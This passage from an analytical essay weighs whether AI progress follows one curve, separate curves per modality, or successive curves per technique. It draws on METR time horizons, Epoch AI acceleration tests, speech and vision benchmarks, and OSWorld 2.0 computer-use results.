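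OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the clearest evidence that the technology kept improving. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older ImageNet model, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, so a chart of those scores would show no difference between them. But CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6% for ResNet-101. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because older models misclassify them, CLIP scored 77.1% and ResNet-101 scored 2.7%.

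There was little left to improve in recognizing common objects in clear photographs. Recognition in general still had much room for improvement, and much of that progress came from CLIP, which learned from captions. This makes it harder to treat vision and language as separate technologies.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has a similar history. Its standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft used a deep neural network to cut the rate on a set of recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 another Microsoft team had reached 5.8% on Switchboard, a different set of calls between strangers. Professional transcribers had a rate of 5.9% on the same recordings, and the team announced that its system had reached human parity.

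IBM researchers repeated the comparison in 2017 with more careful transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. On CallHome, a set of calls between relatives and friends, the transcribers' error rate was 6.8% and the system's was 10.3%. So whether machines had caught up depended on the recordings and on how careful the transcribers were.

Speech recognition accuracy also depended on who was speaking. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The systems were commercial products, and the speech was less tidy than in the usual tests, but the results came years after the claims of human parity.

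OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, made speech recognition more accurate on varied recordings, much as CLIP had done for image recognition on varied pictures. On clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, Whisper and an older system, wav2vec 2.0, both had an error rate of 2.7%. On other collections, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. For conversations at dinner parties, its error rate was 25.5%, compared with 65.8% for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, while wav2vec 2.0 was trained to transcribe using 960 hours of audiobooks.

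Transcription of clear audiobook English was close to its ceiling by then, and few customers would notice further gains. But systems still got one word in four wrong in noisy rooms. Both histories support the idea that a narrow task can have its own S-curve, but neither establishes a ceiling for a whole modality.

### Steps instead of smooth curves

The main empirical objection to the theory comes from *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis. They complained that earlier work often relied on scattered cases and circular definitions, in which a technology counted as new because it began a new S-curve. They instead defined a new technology by the scientific principle behind it. They studied 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. For each technology, they used technical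 journals, company records and similar sources to trace how well the best product on sale each year performed on the quality that mattered most to buyers.

Most of the technologies improved in sudden jumps separated by long periods without improvement, rather than along a single S-curve, and rivals sometimes overtook each other more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sood and Tellis later described how gas-discharge lighting stalled for many years and lost its lead to arc lighting, then regained it with a large improvement after almost 20 years.

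Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the finding into a forecasting method. They extended the data to 25 technologies in six markets, adding outdoor lighting and car batteries. Their model, Step And Wait, estimates how long a technology will go without improving and how large the next jump will be. They held back the last five years of each record and compared the model's forecasts with those of rival models. Given no other information about the technologies, Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 on their scale, compared with 0.27 for the logistic curve (an S-curve) and 0.45 for the exponential. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, which was also lower than the logistic curve's.

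When the models could also use facts such as a technology's age and the number of competitors, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic curve's rose to 0.31. On a second measure, which divides the error by the level of performance, the two tied at 7%. Five years is also a short test period, because a technology that improves rarely may not change in that time. Sood and colleagues recorded only products on sale, so part of the steplike pattern comes from when companies chose to release them, and progress in the laboratory may have been smoother.

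Even so, the finding weakens the separate-curves view where forecasters most want to use it, in judging whether a modality has reached its ceiling. If technologies often stall and then jump, a few flat years in image or music generation are weak evidence of a ceiling. A smooth S-curve fitted to the data would make the ceiling look much more certain than it is.

The idea that technologies improve at different rates still holds. Sood and colleagues found that technologies in the same market tended to improve by similar amounts at similar intervals, but that the fastest and slowest technologies differed widely. Using their model, they estimated that incandescent bulbs went almost 20 years between gains of about 12%, while optical fibre improved roughly ninefold every two years. Some of this gap comes from the units, since a light bulb's efficiency and a data link's speed needn't be comparable.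 The similarity within markets is still what we would expect if technologies in one market shared customers, goals and obstacles.

Under the 2005 definition, a new technology needs a new scientific principle, so text and image generators may not count as separate technologies, because both are neural networks trained in broadly the same way. The case for separate curves then has to rest on differences in data, checking and funding, which could produce separate curves even within a single technology.

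### What separate curves predict

In Becker's version of the single-curve view, if video generation is 18 months behind image generation today, it should still be about 18 months behind in 2030. If each modality has its own curve, the gap could widen or close, or video could overtake image generation. A modality whose output is easy to check could double its abilities several times while another doubled once.

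The views also differ on where progress ends. If all modalities follow a single trend, one that has fallen behind should eventually reach any level of difficulty the others have reached. But if each has its own limit, some may level off for good at levels others pass, and extra spending on the slow ones would bring smaller and smaller gains.

If each modality has its own curve, slowdowns should come at different times. A shortage of chips or money could slow every modality at once under either view, so that kind of slowdown wouldn't help us choose between them. Separate curves would be the better explanation if one modality slowed while its funding continued to grow and the others kept improving. The slowdown would have to appear on tests where scores could still rise substantially, and last longer than the pauses that Sood and Tellis found in technologies that later jumped ahead.

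## The case for successive curves, one for each technique

When a technology stalls for years and then jumps, the cause may be a new technique. On the successive-curves view, AI progress is a series of these stalls and jumps. A flattening curve would then mean that a technique had reached its limit, and performance in the same modality could improve again once researchers found a better one.

Language models are the main example. Until about 2023, companies improved them mostly by pre-training larger models on more text. Ge and colleagues argue that these gains then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason, or work through a problem in many written steps, before answering. Companies teach this skill mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts large numbers of problems and becomes more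 likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning might follow an S-curve because it took up a small share of companies' computing budgets at first, so they could multiply their spending on it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, that spending can't grow much faster than the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that METR's time horizon had been growing about tenfold a year, and forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizable part of spending.

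### Counts of systems and papers

Jin and colleagues apply the idea to the whole history of AI, which they describe as three peaks with two troughs between them. Their formula adds logistic curves together:

If each technique follows its own S-curve, overall progress can be modelled as a sum of logistic curves, L(t) = a0 + a1 / (1 + exp(-(t - m1) / w1)) + a2 / (1 + exp(-(t - m2) / w2)) + ..., where L(t) is the level of capability at time t and a0 is the level before the first technique. Each later term represents one technique, with a as its total gain, m as the time when it reaches half that gain, and w as a measure of how gradually it rises.

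Here a0 is the starting level, and each curve has its own ceiling (a), midpoint (m) and width (w). They fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. As a check, they fitted it to the cumulative number of AI papers on the website arXiv from 2008 to 2023, in fields such as computer vision, language and robotics. They conclude that the current wave, based on deep learning, grew fastest around 2024 and will decline around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough.

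A cumulative count can't fall, so the decline they forecast is in the number of new systems or papers each year. They treat that number as the speed of AI development, although GPT-4 and a much weaker model each count as one system.

The dates are also less certain than they look. Both main datasets end in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint, so they cover only the first half of the latest curve. The forecast for the 2030s comes from the logistic formula, which makes the second half of every curve a mirror image of the first.

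If each new technique adds as much as the last one did, the sum of the curves rises in roughly a straight line. For the sum to look exponential, each curve's ceiling has to be several times higher than the one before, such as 10, then 100, then 1,000.

### A base model multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues use METR's time horizons, which measure capability more directly. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Then they fitted a model with separate curves for two techniques:

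horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

The numbers c and g set the scale. "Base" is what a model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for any model that lacks reasoning training. Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve over time. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because a model can't reason well without a strong base, and reasoning makes a strong base much more useful.

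In the fitted model, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives the size of a typical gap.

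| Fitted model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic curve to minutes and judged it on minutes, and by that measure it looks far better than METR's exponential. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of minutes, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Measuring errors in minutes gives the most weight to the newest models. For example, if a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 11 minutes, when METR measured 5.4, it is wrong by a factor of two and adds 31 to the total of squared errors. An error of only 5% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 182 minutes against METR's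 173, adds 81.

The bottom row shows why the whole table needs to be read with caution. The model with two exponentials includes METR's exponential as a special case, in which reasoning adds nothing, so it could have matched METR's error. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. They acknowledge that such differences in fitting make the comparison unfair, and that they judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

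The split between base models and reasoning is uncertain too. Almost every model in the data after October 2024 could reason, so there is little evidence of how good the newer base models were on their own. The same rise could come from better base models or better reasoning. A more direct test would be to measure how well models predict text straight after pre-training. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a history of its own models' progress on that measure in November 2026 and called on other companies to do the same.

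### Why a product of S-curves slows down

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model. It has k techniques, each following a logistic curve from 0 to 1, with inflection points spaced a distance α apart. Capability is the product of all the curves:

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))

Before the first inflection point, f grows exponentially, as exp(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it keeps growing, but at a falling rate. After the last one, it is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold.

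Taking logarithms shows why. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the slope of log σ(x) is 1 - σ(x). That slope is close to 1 long before the inflection point, exactly one half at it, and close to 0 long after it. The slope of log f is therefore:

k - σ(x - α) - σ(x - 2α) - ... - σ(x - kα)

Every σ in this expression rises with time, so the slope always falls. Growth is fastest at the beginning, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The table gives an example with three techniques, each with a width W of one year. Their inflection points are in years 4, 8 and 12 respectively.

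| Year | Techniques past their inflection point | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 months |
| 6 | 1 | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3 months |
| 14 | 3 | 68 months |

METR's doubling times have become shorter instead. Its original series, published in March 2025, doubled about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with a larger suite of tasks, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14:

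| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old results in both columns. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks, because the new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. But doubling times also shorten within each column.

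Errors in the human times probably don't explain this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take, and METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should.

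Measuring progress by task length may account for some of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are little harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, and the best models crossed that range between 2023 and late 2024. But growth stayed fast afterwards. METR's estimates of the task length models can handle rose from 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every four months.

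The theorem conflicts with this record because it assumes that every technique contributes from the start. That would mean reasoning training was already speeding up progress in 2019, years before anyone used it on a large scale. Ge and colleagues' fitted model avoids this problem by adding 1 to the reasoning term. Until reasoning training exists, the sum equals 1 and has no effect. It then rises to 1 + g and stays there. A new technique can therefore speed up growth for a while, which the theorem rules out.

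Such a technique still provides only a limited number of doublings. If reasoning training eventually makes horizons 16 times longer, that is four doublings, or 16 months of growth at one doubling every four months. Another equally powerful technique would then have to take over. With either version of the formula, exponential growth can't last unless new techniques keep arriving.

### Checking the forecast against later models

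We can test the single logistic curve by working out its ceiling. Its inflection point, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109 minutes. A straight line between the two gives a horizon of about 103 minutes on that date. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

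| Model | Release | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
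| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon exceeded the ceiling by about 40% on the old suite, which Ge and colleagues used. Their paper, dated February 2026, doesn't include the model among its 15, although METR had published its horizon in December 2025. The confidence interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for this result alone to rule out the curve.

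The evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for it as 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. The change of suite accounts for some of the gap, because it raised the estimates for recent models by 7% to 55%. Raising the ceiling by the full 55% puts it at about 5 hours 20 minutes, just above the low end of the interval, but the estimate of 12 hours is still more than twice that. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least three times the adjusted ceiling, although METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable.

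ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could make all of METR's horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the ceiling comes from the same measurements, so such an error would move it along with the later results.

The curve also fits early models badly. It has a ceiling of 206 minutes, and to pass close to the measured horizons of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it has to be so steep that it puts GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute. That is off by more than a factor of ten, but it barely affects the fit when errors are measured in minutes.

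METR's original exponential forecast was also too low. If horizons had kept doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they would have reached a little under four hours by February 2026. The base-and-reasoning model gives similar forecasts up to July, so it was probably too low as well. Neither forecast allowed for how quickly reasoning models would improve.

### After June 2026

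The base-and-reasoning model could still be right about the slowdown, even if the slowdown came at a higher level than predicted. In the model, reasoning passes its inflection point in June 2026 and horizons level off soon after, so results from the second half of the year matter most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), posted on 20 November, updated METR's evaluations with longer and more open-ended tasks. MIT Technology Review reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

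OpenAI's own records also show progress on tasks other than METR's. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Such large gains are hard to reconcile with a plateau that began before spring, but measurements from only two months can't show whether progress slowed after June.

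In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same company's data to argue that progress on real work is much slower than METR's trend implies. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It doesn't show that reasoning has passed its inflection point, because horizons on real work may have been growing more slowly all along. To find a slowdown, we would need to compare growth before and after June on the same tasks.

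### Did reasoning change the trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the main event in the successive-curves account, the arrival of reasoning models, on data not used to fit the curves. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record, used them to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average prediction error over the following six months.

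It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Progress had sped up on the first three. For those three, the best predictions came from two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast.

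This supports the idea that a new technique changed the pace of progress. The evidence isn't specific to reasoning, though, because within the same few months companies were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power while they answered questions. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress has become.

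WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such limits. Also, only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the explanation about training is right, the new technique sped up the skills that companies trained with it, while at least one related skill kept improving at its old pace.

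None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared levels off. They range from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. The comparison can therefore show a speed-up, but not whether base models have reached a plateau or whether reasoning models will.

### What counts as a new technique

The successive-curves view can become circular. If progress flattens, a supporter can say that a technique has run out, and if it continues, that a new one must have arrived. Sood and Tellis made the same complaint about earlier research on S-curves. To avoid this, we have to identify techniques from how developers build their systems, before looking at the results. Reasoning training can be identified this way, since Epoch AI could sort models by whether they had it. But Ge and colleagues note that base and reasoning could each be divided further, into data, training methods and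 network design. With enough small techniques, successive curves would fit nearly any record of progress.

A speed-up at Anthropic is harder to assign to one technique. METR studied the company's internal work for 11 weeks and published a report in November 2026. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but that it couldn't explain why the acceleration had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

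Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. If the figure is roughly correct, AI could shorten the wait between techniques. A series of S-curves could then sustain exponential growth for longer than the past rate of human discoveries would suggest, even if each technique has a ceiling.

Techniques can reach different modalities at different times. Reinforcement learning, for example, is easier to apply to programming than to pictures or songs, which a computer can't easily check. Different techniques may have produced a second rise in image generation. Charts for each modality would then show S-curves at different dates, as the separate-curves view predicts, but each plateau would last only until a better technique reached that modality.

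## Whether different skills improve at the same rate

AI can be much worse at one skill than at another and still be improving equally fast at both. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours for programming and two minutes for office work. If both horizons double every six months, the programming horizon will always be 60 times longer, and office work will trail programming by about three years. If the office horizon instead doubles only once a year, the programming horizon will be 240 times longer after two years, and the ratio will keep growing. Becker's single shifted curve can describe both skills only if they improve at the same rate; otherwise each skill needs its own curve.

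AI's level can differ greatly between skills. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites a speculative estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. Ho contrasts this with OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. In May 2025 the best system completed a little over 40% of them, although the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people about an hour.

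Readers of Ho's essay disagreed about how fast AI would improve on tests that track economic output more closely. One expected slower progress, while METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that such tests would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates".

### METR's study of nine benchmarks

METR published the most direct comparison of levels and rates of improvement in July 2025. It estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, or standard tests, covering subjects such as science, mathematics, software, computer use, self-driving and video.

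As in METR's software series, the method compares models' success rates with the time people take. People also fail, and METR allowed for this in mathematics by dividing the average human time by the share of people who succeeded. A 30-minute problem that half of them solved would count as an hour. When METR had results for individual tasks, it could fit a curve like the one it uses for software:

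odds of success = (horizon / task length)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and 80% gives odds of 4. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. Ho notes that METR's software horizon shrinks to about a quarter when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, which implies a slope of about 1.

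Some benchmarks gave only an overall score for each model. A single score can't determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR had to assume the slope. An imaginary benchmark on which every task takes two minutes shows how much this matters:

| Overall score | Horizon with a slope of 1 | Horizon with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 32 minutes |
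| 90% | 18 minutes | 162 minutes |

If models' success rate rises from 50% to 80%, their estimated time horizon doubles twice with a slope of 1 and four times with a slope of 0.5. Using the wrong slope would therefore distort the estimated rate of progress as well as the horizon itself. Errors in the human times can matter less, because overestimating or underestimating the time for every task by the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time.

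### What METR found

| Domain | 50% time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes | One doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Similar to software in early results | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |
| Video understanding | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |

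Computer use was far behind in level but improving at about the same rate, as Kwa had predicted. Tesla's self-driving system wasn't far behind in level, but it was improving much more slowly.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Domains could still improve at different rates, because exponential growth can be slow. At 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla's horizon would grow by about 50% a year.

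Even the domains in the top row improved at only loosely similar rates. Competition mathematics was at the fast end, where the horizon grew about 50-fold in a year in METR's early results. A horizon that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years, while one that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold. Becker's assumption of a common pace is a reasonable starting point for these subjects, but a two-year forecast based on it could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

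### Why video had no usable horizon

Video-MME tests whether a model can answer questions about videos, the longest of which last about an hour. METR first treated the length of the video as the time a person would need to answer. But people can answer faster by skipping to the relevant part, playing the video at double speed or searching a transcript. Kwa tried a question about a video between 30 minutes and an hour long, and thought it would take about three minutes with a searchable transcript.

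Models' scores also hardly depended on the length of the video, so the slope was close to zero, which makes a horizon almost meaningless. If a model correctly answers 86% of questions about one-minute videos and 84% about one-hour videos, extending the curve to 50% gives a horizon far longer than the age of the universe. Slightly different scores could make it infinite.

This doesn't mean that models understand videos perfectly or have stopped improving. A question's difficulty may depend on whether the answer is in a brief gesture, a line of speech or the order of two events, and the video's length doesn't measure any of these.

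A similar problem occurs within software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR considers price a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and can't explain the result.

METR's finding of similar rates therefore applies only to skills for which how long a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty. We can't infer from it whether video understanding improves at the same rate as programming. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty in making pictures or music. A painter can spend days on a portrait that an image generator produces in seconds, though hands may be hard for both to get right.

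### How far to trust the similar rates

Most of METR's caveats concern which domains it could include. Few of those domains had short time horizons, so the evidence that lagging skills improve as fast as others comes largely from computer use. A skill that is far behind and hardly improving might not have a benchmark.

The choice of benchmarks could also make progress look faster than it is. METR explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. If models don't improve at a task, researchers have less reason to keep testing them on it. A sample of popular benchmarks will then contain too many skills that improved quickly.

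Some benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated them. If the estimates were too long only for the hardest tasks, they would overstate the abilities of newer models and the rate of growth.

In METR's early results, horizons tended to grow faster in domains where they started shorter. This could mean that those domains are catching up, but measurement error can produce the same pattern. If the first estimate for a domain is too low, the domain seems both further behind at the start and quicker to improve afterwards.

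These problems make the study better at ruling out large differences than at confirming small ones. They could easily hide a difference between doubling every four months and doubling every six, but would be unlikely to hide that a skill had stopped improving on a benchmark METR included.

### Computer use since 2025

Models now do well on the revised version of the original OSWorld. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%. People scored about 72% on the original version.

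We can't calculate a growth rate by comparing these scores with the 40% from May 2025. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's developers changed most of the task instructions and scoring programs in July 2025, and later changed about another 10% of the instructions. Around 10% of the tasks also use live websites, so their difficulty can change over time. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so scores near 90% leave little room for improvement.

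OSWorld also tests more than the ability to use a screen. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and could replace much of the pointing and clicking with short programs in another 30%. A model that gets better at programming can therefore score higher even if it reads the screen no better than before.

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), from XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that made OSWorld, introduced a much harder benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to submit an expense claim by reading a set of rules, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and responding to a message that arrives while it works. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the model must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the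 older benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

We can use METR's 2025 ratio to estimate what the scores would be if the gap in level had stayed constant. The best software horizon METR had measured by then was at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. In the table, we assume a slope of 1 and that every task has the median length.

| Gap between software and computer use | Computer-use horizon | Expected score on OSWorld | Expected score on OSWorld 2.0 |
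|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 minutes | 83% | 9% |
| 40 times | 24 minutes | 92% | 20% |
| No gap | 16 hours | 99.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's actual scores | – | 83.5% | 20.6% |

Computer use hadn't caught up with software, or models would have completed most of the new tasks. The scores are roughly what we would expect if the gap had stayed the same for a year while both skills improved. But the calculation is too rough to show that they improved at the same rate, because sixteen hours is a minimum for a different model and errors in the older benchmark lower its scores. Given these problems, the scores might also fit a gap that had doubled or halved.

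The results for tasks of different lengths fit less well. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, and none of those that take 163 minutes or more. If the shortest tasks take 20 minutes on average, the horizons in the table imply that a model should complete 33% to 55% of them. Something besides their length seems to make these tasks difficult for models.

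XLANG Lab's researchers reached a similar conclusion by comparing which tasks are hard for people and for AI. They counted a task as easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes, and as easy for AI if five models averaged more than 70% of the available credit. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for AI, and 44% were hard for AI. In one hotel-booking task, for example, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but a model chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. The researchers concluded that time-horizon trends from software transfer "only partially" to computer use.

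METR attributed the gap in 2025 partly to poor perception. Perception was still a problem in 2026, but it no longer explained most failures on OSWorld 2.0. The models could usually click the right button or write the necessary code. They more often failed because they forgot an instruction, missed new information or submitted their work without checking it. These weaknesses affect any long task, whether or not it involves a screen, so getting better at keeping track of long tasks might improve software and computer use together.

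Models also differed in how much they relied on vision. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to applications. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* found problems with reading the screen in 20% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 46% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, which used the visible interface more. GPT-5.5 may have had fewer of these problems because it avoided the screen, rather than because it read the screen better. If companies can get around a weak skill by using a strong one, a model's usefulness may improve faster than the weak skill does.

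### Newer scores under different rules

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose later in 2026, but most aren't comparable with the June results. A new release of the benchmark on 8 August changed tasks and scoring. Some developers then used only the tasks that don't need an internet connection. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that teaches itself to use unfamiliar software, reports results on 82 such tasks and counts one task that failed to start as a zero.

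Developers also choose between two kinds of score. The binary score is the share of tasks a model completes in full, while the partial score also gives credit for individual checkpoints. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but a much lower binary score (13.0% against 18.2%). Comparing one model's partial score with another's binary score could suggest a large improvement where there was none.

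Results can vary even for the same model. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with the same tool setting, with binary scores of 44.33% and 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Both scores are well above the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 achieved in June. Part of that rise is probably real, but the 13-point gap between the two Opus 5 entries is too large to calculate a reliable doubling time from these scores.

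A better comparison comes from two sets of results that OpenAI published for the offline tasks in the August release. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists partial-credit scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used simulated delays in both cases. Progress clearly continued, but converting the 6.9-point gain into a time horizon would require knowing which tasks the models completed.

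There is a similar obstacle for software, because METR's estimates are reliable only up to 16 hours. Researchers would need reliable time horizons for both skills, preferably from the same models, to find out whether the gap is still between 40 and 100 times.

### Self-driving and robotics

Tesla's record is the strongest evidence in METR's study that skills improve at different rates. The time Tesla's system could drive without help took about 20 months to double, while time horizons on software tasks doubled several times a year. A forecast that assumed the same rate for both would soon greatly overestimate Tesla's progress.

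It's less clear how far this applies to self-driving in general. Tesla is one company, and a frontier should follow the best system at each date, which may have been Waymo's. But the figures Waymo published in 2025 cover crashes and injuries, not how often a person had to take over, so they can't go on the same scale as Tesla's. The Tesla estimate was also not very stable, since METR's early results put the improvement at sixfold in three years, or nearly 0.9 doublings a year. Even that rate is much slower than the pace in software.

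The 50% horizon is also a strange measure for a car, which has to succeed on far more than half its trips. Suppose a car has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and is equally likely to need help in every minute of driving. Its 99% horizon, the length of trip it would complete without help 99% of the time, would be only about a minute and a half. In this example, though, the 99% horizon would still double whenever the 50% horizon did.

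The risk in driving varies from minute to minute, and rare events are the hardest to test. A system could complete thousands of ordinary trips without showing how it would handle an unusual junction or a police officer directing traffic. METR estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths.

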